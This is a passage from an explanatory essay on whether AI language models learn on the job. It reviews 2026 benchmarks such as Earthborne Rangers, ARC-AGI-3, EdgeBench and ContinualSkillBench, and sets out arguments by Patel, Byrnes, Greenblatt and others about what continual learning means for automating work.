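The companies may have trained their newer models on Earthborne Rangers after Epoch published the test, and Epoch thought in July that focused training could raise scores. But a model that already knew the game would also do better in the run of two playthroughs, so such training should not by itself produce a high learning score. General training in how to explore and take notes might produce one, and a model with that training really would be better at learning.

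The weights of these models did not change during play. Epoch has observed that more capable models take better notes and have higher learning scores, which suggests that poor notes were a large part of the July models' problem. In July this benchmark was good evidence for the second step of the argument, that released models do not learn from their work as people do. By December it had become evidence against the stronger claim that language models as a type cannot learn on the job.

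### What the auditors found

Epoch hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the first version of the test in July. The auditors called it "extremely well constructed" as a game benchmark. They accepted that it might measure continual learning but complained of "under-eliciting", meaning that the set-up gave models too little help to show what they could do. They had seen models leave contradictions in their notes and fill the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of the long-term strategies they needed.

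Epoch rejected most of their suggestions:

| Suggestion | Epoch's response |
|---|---|
| Run the test without notes or without compaction | Compared long runs with runs of two playthroughs instead, because even one playthrough needs several compactions |
| Make models reorganize their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping notes in order is part of the ability it wants to measure |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because they cost much more and had little effect |
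| Warn models before compaction and compact between games | Declined, because a model on a long job has to cope with compaction |
| Use one method of compaction for every model | Declined with regret, because customers would normally use the developer's own method |

Epoch's own measurements support the auditors. In August it compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction when the context window was nearly full. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (about 2.8 of the 21 objectives) and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower (about 2.5 objectives). So one harness setting could change a model's score as much as the eight practice games did for most of the models Epoch reported on in October.

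Epoch concedes that its test probably does not show the most that models can learn, and says it prefers to test them "out of the box". That approach suits a firm that wants to buy a product and start using it, but it is less useful for judging what language models can do, because a harness is easy to change. For example, a developer could add an instruction to resolve contradictions in the model's notes, as a manager would tell a new employee to do.

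### ARC-AGI-3

People also differ from models, or used to, in how quickly they work out a game they have never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and François Chollet co-founded, released a test of this in March 2026. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and the test's scoring follows that definition.

Each game in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a square. There are no instructions or stated goal, so the player presses something, sees what changes and starts guessing. The first level is easy enough that random play occasionally completes it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers use no letters, numbers or familiar symbols and avoid resemblances to existing games. They published 25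 games as a demonstration and kept 110 for testing.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the model used)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, it scores 25 per cent. The model can think for any length of time between actions without losing points. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. Extra credit for beating the baseline is capped.

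About 500 members of the public tried the games, ten for each game. The foundation paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they completed. Its claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game got through every level. Many games had six or more successful players. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, so it leaves out those who got stuck.

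At launch, the leading models all scored very low, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40, GPT-5.4 at 0.20 and Grok-4.20 at 0.10. The foundation stopped a model once it had taken five times as many actions as the human median. Completing a level within that limit earns about 4 per cent or more, so scores this low mean the models completed hardly any levels.

A special harness could change this for particular games. Researchers who had seen three of the public games built harnesses for them, and the foundation then tried the harnesses on the other public games. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at zero on another game. The model could evidently play some of the games if people supplied the right strategy, so the foundation decided to exclude such harnesses from its official scores.

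Later in the year GPT-6 Astra completed nearly everything. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results in two general harnesses on a hidden set of 55 games:

| Reasoning effort | Only the notes that the model chose to keep | Private reasoning kept between turns, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Both columns use the same weights, so the gap comes from what the harness carries over between turns. At low effort, Astra worked out far more than it wrote down. Woolford and Suzuki's agent lost its plan during compaction for much the same reason.

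With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

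Some of Astra's notes show how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate experiment where it could also run code, Astra faced a maze with guards. It wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. The people in the human tests had no scratch pad and could not write programs, so that experiment is not a fair comparison with them.

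Astra needed less experience than a person but cost far more. Its run at maximum effort with preserved reasoning cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while people cost about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

Practice on similar games could explain some of the rise since March. The foundation suspects that models had practised on puzzles like its earlier ones, because Gemini 3 used the right colour code for them without having been told it. For this reason, it made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 quite different from the public ones, and it has reported no similar sign of practice in Astra. Even if OpenAI trained Astra on many strange games, Astra still had to work out the hidden ones for itself. That would fit Amodei's view that broad practice before release makes models better at learning afterwards.

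### Quick adaptation and lasting skill

A person can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes. Lessons from the first level help on the fourth, but most are useless in the next game. Astra's results are strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn something new by acting and watching what happens. They don't show that it would keep improving over months, because the test doesn't measure learning over that much time.

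Earthborne Rangers comes closer. Ten playthroughs take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours. By the last one, the harness has compacted the model's history well over a dozen times, so the model can have kept hardly anything from the early games except through notes and summaries. Opus 5.5's five extra objectives persisted through those compactions. They would probably persist after the session ends, since the notes are files that a harness could load again.

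But the model plays the same five days each time, so its lessons only have to help it replay those days. Epoch could test for a broader skill by giving a model's notes to a fresh copy of it and having the copy play the rest of the campaign. It is also unclear how long the improvement continues. People can keep improving at this game for dozens of playthroughs, whereas Patel objected that a model starts well and then doesn't get better. Epoch stopped its 18-playthrough runs in September because they had helped earlier models so little, so its standard test no longer shows whether a model that improves over ten games would keep improving over the next eight.

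## Whether models get better over a series of work tasks

A player of Earthborne Rangers gets the same five days every time, but someone who writes newsletters for clients has to write a different one each time. Experience at work therefore has to help with tasks that are partly new. In 2026 several research groups built tests of whether models' experience helps in this way, using databases, sales forecasts, legal questions and engineering projects. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout.

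### A disguised database

Asawa and colleagues, who devised the gain measure, published their test in June. In one part, a model takes the role of an analyst who has just joined a company with a badly labelled database. The database holds Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments. The model has to answer 40 questions about it, such as how many verified purchases there are in electronics.

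The model gets no description of how the data is organized, and the researchers made it hard to guess. They shortened the column names, such as "price" to "prc". Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Some columns are decoys, such as an out-of-date average rating that exists for only 30 per cent of office products. Even an excellent programmer could not know these things in advance, but she would have to discover each only once.

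The model may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer scores zero, and a right one scores

1 − (queries used / 15)

A right answer after nine queries therefore earns 0.4, and after one query 0.93.

After question 20, the researchers reorganize the database. They add a second price column to Electronics with the current prices but leave the old column in place. They also remove some rows from a table about instruments, add "legacy" to its name, and create a new table to replace it. A model that keeps using the old price column will get a believable wrong answer and no error message.

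Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on this series. It averaged 0.551 per question with its experience and 0.205 when it started each question afresh, so its normalized gain was

(0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) = 0.44

This slightly understates what it learned, because a score of 1 would require answering every question without looking at the data, which is hardly possible. If the maximum score instead meant using one query per question, the gain would be 0.48.

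Asawa and colleagues often saw models hold on to mistaken beliefs that they had formed early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

### Six kinds of work

The best system over the whole test was also the simplest. It was Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history left in the context window, and its normalized gain averaged 25.4 per cent. The scores for each series show how uneven that average is:

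| Series | What there is to learn | Length | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | How demand grows in three cities | 12 yearly forecasts | 71% |
| Database | How the tables work | 40 questions | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 90 scans | 24% |
| Software repair | Where things are in two projects | 19 bugs | 23% |
| Patient survival | Which traits matter in an invented disease | 20 sets of records | 7% |
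| Poker | How three predictable opponents play | 120 hands | 3% |

Without the furniture series, the average would be 16 per cent. In that series, the shop shows the model one store's sales for one year and then discards the records. A system that keeps copies soon has several years of data from all three cities, while one that starts afresh has to forecast from one year in one city. Much of the gain may come from having more data, which is useful to an employer but a modest kind of learning. In the poker and patient survival tasks, where the model had to work out a hidden pattern and apply it to new cases, experience added very little.

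Several systems had a dedicated way of storing memories. Five of the set-ups ran on the same model, GPT-5.4, which makes them easy to compare:

| Set-up with GPT-5.4 | Normalized gain | Cost of all six series |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in the context window | 20.1% | $18 |
| Codex, with compaction | 14.6% | $27 |
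| The playbook method of Zhang and colleagues | 8.6% | $63 |
| A notepad that the model rewrites | 7.8% | $14 |

Mem0 and the plain history are tied, because the difference between them is within their margins of error of six and nine points, and the other methods did worse. However, the series of tasks were short enough to suit a plain history, and six months of work would be too long for one.

Keeping notes could also lower a model's score. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 317 big blinds (the larger of the game's two compulsory bets) when it played each hand afresh, and 115 when it kept notes. The opponent changed four times during the series, so notes about one opponent may have misled the model against the next. But the same set-up got the highest score of all on furniture sales.

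Models could overreact to feedback as well as ignore it. After a slightly disappointing score, one model decided that it had forecast too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When the next score was slightly lower, it decided that it had forecast too few and predicted growth from 321 to 580 within five years. In the simple update rule from the theory of two memory systems, this corresponds to an ε much too close to 1.

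### History or written skills

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on longer series. Each series had 100 tasks in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics or office work, ordered roughly from easy to hard. After every task the model received feedback and could write or revise skill files for use in later tasks.

Three models in five fields gave 15 comparisons between working through the series in order and starting each task afresh. Working in order gave better results in 14, or in 13 if tasks on which a run produced no valid answer are included. Some improvements were large, such as GPT-5.3-Codex's rise from 32 to 86 per cent on healthcare questions that required an exact answer.

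The model probably improved partly by learning how the grader wanted answers written, since feedback on other questions is unlikely to have taught it that much medicine. A new employee has to learn this too, and the copywriter's client would be delighted with a model that picked up her house style so fast, but it is a much smaller achievement than getting better at medicine.

Guan and colleagues also ran two of the models on three fields with the history and feedback but no skill files. Averaged over the six combinations of model and field, the models scored 0.465 when starting afresh, 0.569 with the history and feedback, and 0.568 with skill files added. The files helped where a task had a fixed procedure or a strict format, while the plain history was often better for open-ended work. GPT-4o, the weakest model, wrote more skills than the stronger ones but reused them less, so judging which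 experiences to turn into general rules seems to be a separate ability.

### Five assignments in one job

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, has the materials most like those of a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which are based on their own work and cover 89 roles. Each task has five linked assignments, called levels. In one task, a company makes chips from an old version of a processor design. The system first works out what moving to the newest version would involve. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts newer repairs to the old design, checks the design's security, and writes customers a notice about known faults. Each assignment draws on the earlier ones.

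To reach the next level, a system has to satisfy every item on a checklist that the professional wrote. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best:

| Level | Passed with one submission | Passed with feedback and one revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| 2 | 49.2% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 39.2% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| All levels | 42.2% | 47.7% |

It finished 28 of the 120 tasks. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and a revision added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

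Levels that a system never reaches count as failures. This alone would produce a fall like the one from 86 to 23 per cent, so the fall does not show that the system failed to learn from its earlier assignments. A system that never learned anything and had a 75 per cent chance of passing each level it attempted would clear the first level in 75 per cent of tasks, then 56, 42, 32 and 24 per cent, for an overall result of 46 per cent. Those figures are very close to the ones for Opus 5.

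The levels also get harder, with the average checklist growing from 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. A system with a 99 per cent chance of getting each item right would pass 83 per cent of first levels and 69 per cent of fifth levels. Opus 5 passed 66 per cent of the second levels it reached and 70 per cent of the fifth levels. Its steady pass rate on harder work could be a sign of learning, but it could equally mean that Opus 5 reached the later levels only on tasks that suited it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these pass rates mix the two effects.

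The long checklists also make grading less reliable. An AI grader checked the work, and in a sample it agreed with people on 96.9 per cent of items. If its disagreements were independent, it would agree with people on all 37 items only 31 per cent of the time. The share of assignments graded wrongly is certainly smaller than the remaining 69 per cent, because work with one real fault fails anyway and disagreements probably cluster on ambiguous items. Still, the longer checklist makes the grader more likely to fail a flawless fifth assignment by mistake than a flawless first one.

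The choice of harness mattered more than feedback. With feedback, six models passed an average of 28.2 per cent of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8 per cent in OpenClaw, both open harnesses. Better memory in Hermes-Agent could explain the gap, but so could better handling of files and tools.

Zhao and colleagues did not run the systems with their memory reset before each task, so the test mostly measures how difficult the tasks were. It is good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could not finish most long professional assignments to an expert's standard, but we can't tell from it whether they would have done any worse without their experience.

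### A lead that shrinks

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) did make the comparison with a reset. The study gave five agents series of three to five related data analysis problems, such as forecasting electricity use from several sources or finding the formulas behind sets of measurements. Each agent had 30 minutes per problem and could submit as many solutions as it liked. In one run it kept its conversation, files and code from the earlier problems, and in the other it started each problem without them.

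The researchers scored all the submissions afterwards on a common 100-point scale and compared the best solution that each run had found at four moments:

| Share of the time used | Average lead of the experienced agents |
|---|---|
| 25% | 24.0 points |
| 50% | 15.7 points |
| 75% | 6.5 points |
| 100% | 1.2 points |

At the halfway point all five agents did better with experience. By the deadline only two still did, Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6.

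The early lead comes largely from the scoring, which gives an agent zero points until it submits a working solution. The fresh agents took between 8.5 and 18.7 minutes on average to produce one, and the experienced agents took between 6.1 and 9.5. So a quarter of the way through, at seven and a half minutes, the table often compares an experienced agent that has a solution with a fresh agent that has none. After their first working solution, the experienced agents improved it no more than the fresh ones did. They had learned how to get started, which helps much more when the time limit is half an hour than when it is a week.

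The agents' logs contain some clear cases of learning. In a series of problems about electricity transformers, Sonnet 4.6 identified that a new problem had the same structure as the last one. It reused its code, adjusted it to the new data and dropped a part that no longer helped. Its first solution had an error of 0.53, while a fresh copy of the model got no lower than 0.60 in the whole half hour.

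Opus 5 overcorrected after a failure, much as people do when they have just missed a deadline. It began one series with a long computation, ran out of time and delivered nothing. It then wrote itself a rule to submit something valid within about three minutes, before any fine-tuning. On a later problem it followed the rule, trained a simple model on part of the data and made two submissions. A fresh copy of Opus 5 made eight submissions and got a better result, 0.998 against 0.978. The rule may not fully explain the difference, because other programs were competing for the same computer at the time.

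Qin and colleagues also tested written lessons on their own. Every session started afresh, but the agent received cards summarizing earlier experiments from either the same series or an unrelated one. Compared with having no cards, Sonnet 4.6 finished 14.7 points higher with cards from the same series and 14.9 points higher with unrelated cards. GPT-5.4 gained 5.0 and 4.8 points, respectively. Any notes on forecasting may remind an agent of good habits, or the agents without cards may have had bad luck, since this part of the study covered only four problems.

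Most of the other comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs. When the researchers repeated the GPT-5.6-Sol comparison three times, the model's advantage in finding good solutions early varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the average advantage of 6.1 points they report. The results for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6, at about 21 points each, are much less likely to be due to chance.

In June, Yiheng Shu and colleagues published AgentCL, a related test with series of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning. Qin and colleagues cite it for the point that keeping experience does not necessarily help.

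### Twelve hours on one task

A system can also gain experience within a single task if the task is long enough. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a July study from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, examined this with 134 tasks that keep an agent busy for at least 12 hours and that took human experts an average of 57 hours. The tasks include large software projects, mathematical proofs, and financial and legal documents. The agent can test its work as it goes and repeatedly submit it to a hidden grader that returns a score or comments.

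In one task the agent had to recreate the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions in 12 hours, but only 27 noticeably raised its best score. It could see from the comments it received which parts of the analysis were weakest. It spent the fifth hour on the motion of the two black holes, raising its score for that part from 64 to 89, then left that part alone and repaired the rest. Its overall score rose from 43 to 67 out of 100.

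Progress on any one task tends to be uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all 134, however, the best score so far follows a smooth curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent and Smax is the score that the curve approaches in the end. The agent reaches half of Smax at time tmid, and β measures how steeply the score rises. With Smax = 60, tmid = 2 hours and β = 1, the scores are:

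| Hours | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 30 | 45 | 51 | 55 |

Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models in the main comparison, averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. The formula fits all five models very closely. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest to within about a point, and a smaller set of 72-hour runs followed the same shape.

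*EdgeBench* offers a theory of the shape. Suppose a task consists of many small parts, and that solving one part makes related parts easier. Progress then speeds up as the solved share, x, grows, and slows down as less remains. If each further part also takes a larger search than the one before, what matters is the proportion by which the time grows:

dx / d(log t) = β · x · (1 − x)

Solving this equation gives the curve above, with x = S/Smax. In the example, 12 more minutes after the second hour add 1.4 points, while 72 more minutes after the twelfth hour add 0.7 points.

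The theory is plausible, but the fit is weak evidence for it. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the theory's curve. As with the power law of practice, the average curve may also differ in shape from the individual curves.

There is a more basic problem. The best score so far can never fall, so it rises even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose a program submits random answers, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. Its best score after n attempts is, on average,

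100 · n / (n + 1) = 100 / (1 + 1/n)

That gives 50 after one attempt, 67 after two and 91 after ten. It is also exactly the *EdgeBench* formula, with β = 1 and attempts in place of hours, so pure luck could produce a perfect fit to the curve.

The researchers tested whether the number of tries could explain the improvement. On 17 tasks, they compared Opus 4.8 working for 12 hours without a break with the best of six separate two-hour attempts, each started from scratch. The continuous run scored 43.0 points, and the best of the separate attempts scored 36.1. The number of tries cannot explain this 6.9-point difference.

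Some of the gain may not come from learning, though. The continuous agent kept its unfinished work as well as its lessons, and a half-built program makes the rest easier to build. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a fresh agent the unfinished work without the history, or the history without the work. A related comparison suggests that the history matters. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with room for a million tokens of context than with room for 200,000, although it had the same access to its files in both cases.

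### Learning speed and its doubling

*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It chose 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts were similar, scoring about 7 points, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their previous best score, though newer models did not always submit more often.

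Two models can make similar first attempts even if one starts with more knowledge. Likewise, two engineers may hand in equally rough first drafts, and one may then improve hers faster because she already knows more about engines, not because she learns more from the comments. The doubling is good evidence that newer agents make much better use of two hours, but it's unclear how much of that is faster learning. The doubling can't continue for long on these tasks because the scores stop at 100.

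### Within one task and from one to the next

Agents improve a great deal during a long task but carry much less over to the next one, though the tests use different scales, so the comparison is inexact. On *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 gained 12 points between its second and twelfth hours and did better than separate attempts could. In the study by Qin and colleagues, three of the five agents did equally well on later problems with or without experience, to within a point.

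This is probably because all the feedback within a single task is relevant to it. If a client comments on a newsletter all day, every comment concerns that newsletter, and the next draft shows whether a change has worked. When the model works on another newsletter a month later, it has to decide which comments were about newsletters in general and which were only about the first one. Models got this wrong in two ways. Those using the database kept relying on outdated facts, and Opus 5 turned one missed deadline into a rule for everything. In both *Continual Learning Bench* and *ContinualSkillBench*, keeping the whole history worked about as well as the best attempts to distil lessons from it, or better, which suggests that the weakness is in how models distil lessons.

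An employer who tries to get around this by treating six months of newsletters as one long task may see diminishing gains, because the curve for a long task flattens. In the example with a limit of 60 points, the agent has 51 after 12 hours, and even a thousand hours would add fewer than nine. People's practice curves flatten too, and a job involves a series of new problems rather than the single problem in a test.

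These results may already be out of date, because they come from models such as Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, and not from GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. At Earthborne Rangers, the models from July learned nothing measurable, while some from the autumn learned a lot. Newer models could also have become better at learning from work with databases and sales forecasts. The comparisons also leave out methods for updating a model's weights after release, such as self-distillation, so nobody knows whether these would help a model carry lessons from one work task to another.

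The most serious gap in these studies is that they do not measure how much people would gain from the same tasks. A normalized gain of 25 per cent sounds low, but an analyst might not do better over 40 questions about a database that had been disguised and then rearranged. Asawa and colleagues had experts check that the series were realistic and learnable, but did not measure how much the experts themselves would learn. One could hire two groups of analysts, give the first all 40 questions, and start the second at question 21. The difference between their scores on questions 21 to 40 would be the human gain, and the models could take the same test.

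## Whether matching human performance requires learning on the job

A model might learn less than an analyst from forty questions about a database and still be the better hire, if its first answer is better than her fortieth. But according to the third step of the argument, for at least some work, nothing makes up for a model's inability to learn on the job. The fourth step is the conclusion that models cannot do some human work at a human level. Whether these steps are correct depends on what we mean by matching a person.

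### What "matching" can mean

An agency that needs one newsletter by Friday only needs it to be as good as a copywriter's. A model can meet that kind of standard without learning on the job if its developer can build the skill in beforehand, as AlphaZero showed by playing chess better than people while its weights were frozen. An agency filling a post cares more about how good the work will be after six months. A researcher may instead want to know whether a model can acquire new skills as well as a person can, regardless of the skills it already has.

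The comparison after six months is less simple than it sounds. Suppose that a model's newsletters score 0.8 from the first day and never improve. A new copywriter starts at 0.5, her best possible score is 0.9, and she halves the gap every month:

her score after t months = 0.9 − 0.4 × (1/2)^t

The employee matches the model after two months. Her earlier newsletters were worse, though, so her average since joining doesn't reach the model's 0.8 until late in the sixth month. If a new model released in the fourth month scores 0.92, she never catches up. A model that learns nothing can therefore be worth as much as an employee who learns, if it starts high enough or is replaced soon enough, but not in a job that every newcomer, human or model, does badly.

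It also matters which person we compare the model with. Patel points out that people differ enormously in what they add to an office, whereas copies of a model are about equally capable. He thinks much of the value comes from the best few people. If so, a model that matches the median worker will be worth less than we might expect, and one that matches the best will be worth far more.

Some definitions of intelligence make learning necessary from the start. François Chollet, in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines it as efficiency in acquiring skill. In simplified form, he averages the following over many tasks:

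(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems with no relevant knowledge both learn to write newsletters that a client accepts, one after three corrections and the other after 300. By Chollet's measure, the first is a hundred times as intelligent at this task. A system that came with every skill in the economy but could learn nothing more would score very low, although employers could give it any existing job. His definition is good for researchers who want to build systems that learn, but it doesn't show which jobs require such a system. Even by his standard, models have improved a lot, since GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

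Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), compare models with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities, each worth 10 points. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57 out of 100. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 points for retrieving what it knew without making things up, and none for storing new long-term memories. A model with full marks on the other nine abilities but none for storing memories would score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows as a workaround that hides the missing ability. They do not say which jobs a model without this ability could not do, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that would make human labour obsolete.

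Ilya Sutskever treats the ability to learn as the goal itself. He told Patel in November 2025 that if AGI means a finished mind that can already do every job, people are not AGIs either, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning. The superintelligence he had in mind was more like a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who could learn to become a programmer or a doctor. He also compared models to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He expected another student, who does well after 100 hours, to have the better career. If he is right, contest results make models look more employable than they are. But the second student has an advantage only when the work differs from the practice, and developers can keep training models on a wider range of tasks.

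### One laboratory's slides

Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who did not expect AI to take over her work soon. She had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that classifying images was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it.

Patel thought the researcher had missed what makes human workers valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next small task will be something else. If her job includes a hundred such judgements, and collecting the data and training a model costs $2,000 for each, the laboratory would spend $200,000 to replace one person, and more whenever it changed its methods. A new colleague can learn the difference when someone points at a dot and says it is only debris.

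The example shows that a worker has to take in local information after starting the job, but not that a model's weights have to change. A harness could put fifty labelled slides into the context window, along with the remark about debris, and the laboratory could find out within a day whether that was enough. If the model failed, the cause might be poor vision, since GPT-5 got only 4 of the 10 points for vision on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

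Patel makes a stronger point about the number of tasks in a job. He writes that people do a hundred things a day that depend on judgement and on what they have learned at work, and that these tasks change from day to day. Someone could assemble examples for any one of them, but anyone who tried to do so for all of them would have to notice which ones mattered, and would then be doing a good part of the job.

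### Whether slow adoption shows a missing ability

Companies have not replaced more of their staff with models, which seems odd if models are so capable. A common explanation is that firms take years to adopt any new technology. Patel calls this "cope" and argues that a model with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring people is also risky because it is hard to tell who is good, but an employer could start another copy of a model that had already done the job well.

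Patel borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants join a new economy almost at once, so a machine with the same abilities should too. Patel adds that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that AI companies' revenue in December 2025 was four orders of magnitude smaller. That overstates the gap. If the wages come to $20 trillion, a ten-thousandth is $2 billion, and OpenAI alone was already earning several times that. But a gap of about a thousandfold would still need explaining.

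Immigrants don't always fit in so quickly. A doctor who moves abroad may spend years requalifying before she can treat anyone, even though she is just as skilled as before. Firms may likewise keep a capable model away from clients because of liability, confidentiality or habit. Patel is probably right that missing abilities explain much of the delay, since companies hire strangers all the time. But learning on the job is only one of the abilities that may be missing. A model that couldn't use the accounting software, or that sometimes made up invoices, would be just as hard to employ.

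Patel partly accepts this. He writes that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He expects that by 2030 models will have made significant progress at continual learning but still be unable to do all knowledge work, and that he will then be pointing to other things they lack.

### Imitating someone who is learning

Byrnes (2026) makes a separate argument for the limit in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. The argument starts with a program that learns to play the video game Breakout. It begins with random moves and improves over a million rounds as its weights change. A second network learns from this whole process to predict the first program's next move, much as a language model in pretraining learns to predict a writer's next word. The second network then plays the game with its weights frozen.

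The second network may imitate a beginner or an expert well, because it was trained on the moves of both. Byrnes doubts that it could start as a beginner and become an expert, because it would have to work out, with its own weights fixed, how a million changes would have altered the weights of a different network. An imitator with unlimited computing power could discover the learning program that produced the moves and run it, but a real network can only learn the closest approximation that its own layers can compute.

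By this argument, a model can write as the copywriter did in her first week or as she does now, but imitating her prose has not taught it how she got from one to the other. Byrnes grants that a model can reproduce a small amount of learning in its context window, but denies that it can reproduce the twenty years of learning that turn a fifteen-year-old into a world expert.

Byrnes defends the claim with a thought experiment. Developers train a model on everything except linear algebra and what depends on it, then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. A typical sentence in those books connects one unfamiliar idea to another. To understand eigenvectors, for example, the model has to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. It has to build up this understanding within a fixed number of layers before it writes the next token, and it starts again with the same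 weights for the token after that. A student would spend some weeks on the books and could then read the sentence at a glance. Byrnes predicts that the model would never answer hard questions that went beyond the books.

One commenter replied that the model could write explanations to itself, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write them well. A plain sentence about matrices, written after some effort, would leave the early layers less to work out on the next pass. Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbook, and that no textbook can explain eigenvectors in one pass to a reader who has never encountered matrices. Nobody has run the experiment, but the commenter seems right that a good explanation reduces the work needed to understand a concept, and Byrnes seems right that it can't always eliminate that work.

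Even if Byrnes is right, few jobs are like this. What a copywriter learns about a client is specific to that client, but she builds it from ideas that any well-read person already has, such as irony, length and the tone of a bank. A model that has read most of what people have published starts with those ideas. It would struggle in a field that didn't exist when it was trained, or perhaps in a company whose private software had become very different from anything outside it. Byrnes says models often fail with such software.

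He also warns readers not to infer that language models are stupid or that they cannot lead to superintelligence. His argument is about learning by imitation, so it does not rule out adding another procedure for changing the weights, such as self-distillation, that could provide what imitation does not.

### Greenblatt's two differences of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, replied to Patel's June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025). He agreed that learning on the job is very useful and that white-collar work would not be automated on a massive scale without further progress. But he did not think people learn in a way that models cannot. Workers notice that something went well or badly, either because a colleague tells them or because they look at the result, and they adjust. Reinforcement learning could follow the same pattern.

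He thinks models are worse than people at two parts of this. They judge their own work less reliably, particularly when they are also being trained to score well on that judgement, and they learn less from each example. He says both differences are quantitative and shrinking.

A difference in how much experience a learner needs can still decide whether it can do a job. The copywriter's client makes about ten corrections to each weekly newsletter. A model that needs 50 corrections to learn her taste will have them in five weeks, but one that needs 5,000 won't have them for about ten years. Greenblatt argues that developers will compensate for poor sample efficiency with more computing, practice environments that the model builds for itself, and sharing what one copy learns with all the others. He estimates that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected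 training runs of 10²⁷ soon, which is over 3,000 times as many. So a company can use a model that learns much less efficiently than a person if it can gather or generate the experience the model needs, but it often can't do this for one client's taste.

Greenblatt's more damaging reply is that something else usually holds models back. In mid-2025 they could not match programmers who had three hours to finish a task. A person new to a project doesn't learn much about it in three hours, so he blamed the failure on models working poorly on their own or simply being confused. More generally, if a model does worse than a newcomer on a short task, a lack of learning on the job can hardly be the reason. He accepted that it might well be why models fall short on Patel's podcast work, but thought some ordinary training on Patel's edits would fix that if anyone sold it as a convenient product.

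### Retraining and pooled experience

Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast *AI 2027*, suggested, as discussed earlier, that thousands of copies could together learn a job faster than one person. He thinks of a developer's models as a kind of company that learns on the job even though no single copy learns much. Some copies study customer complaints and find that the models are bad at a certain skill. Others build exercises for that skill, and the developer trains on the results and releases the improved model.

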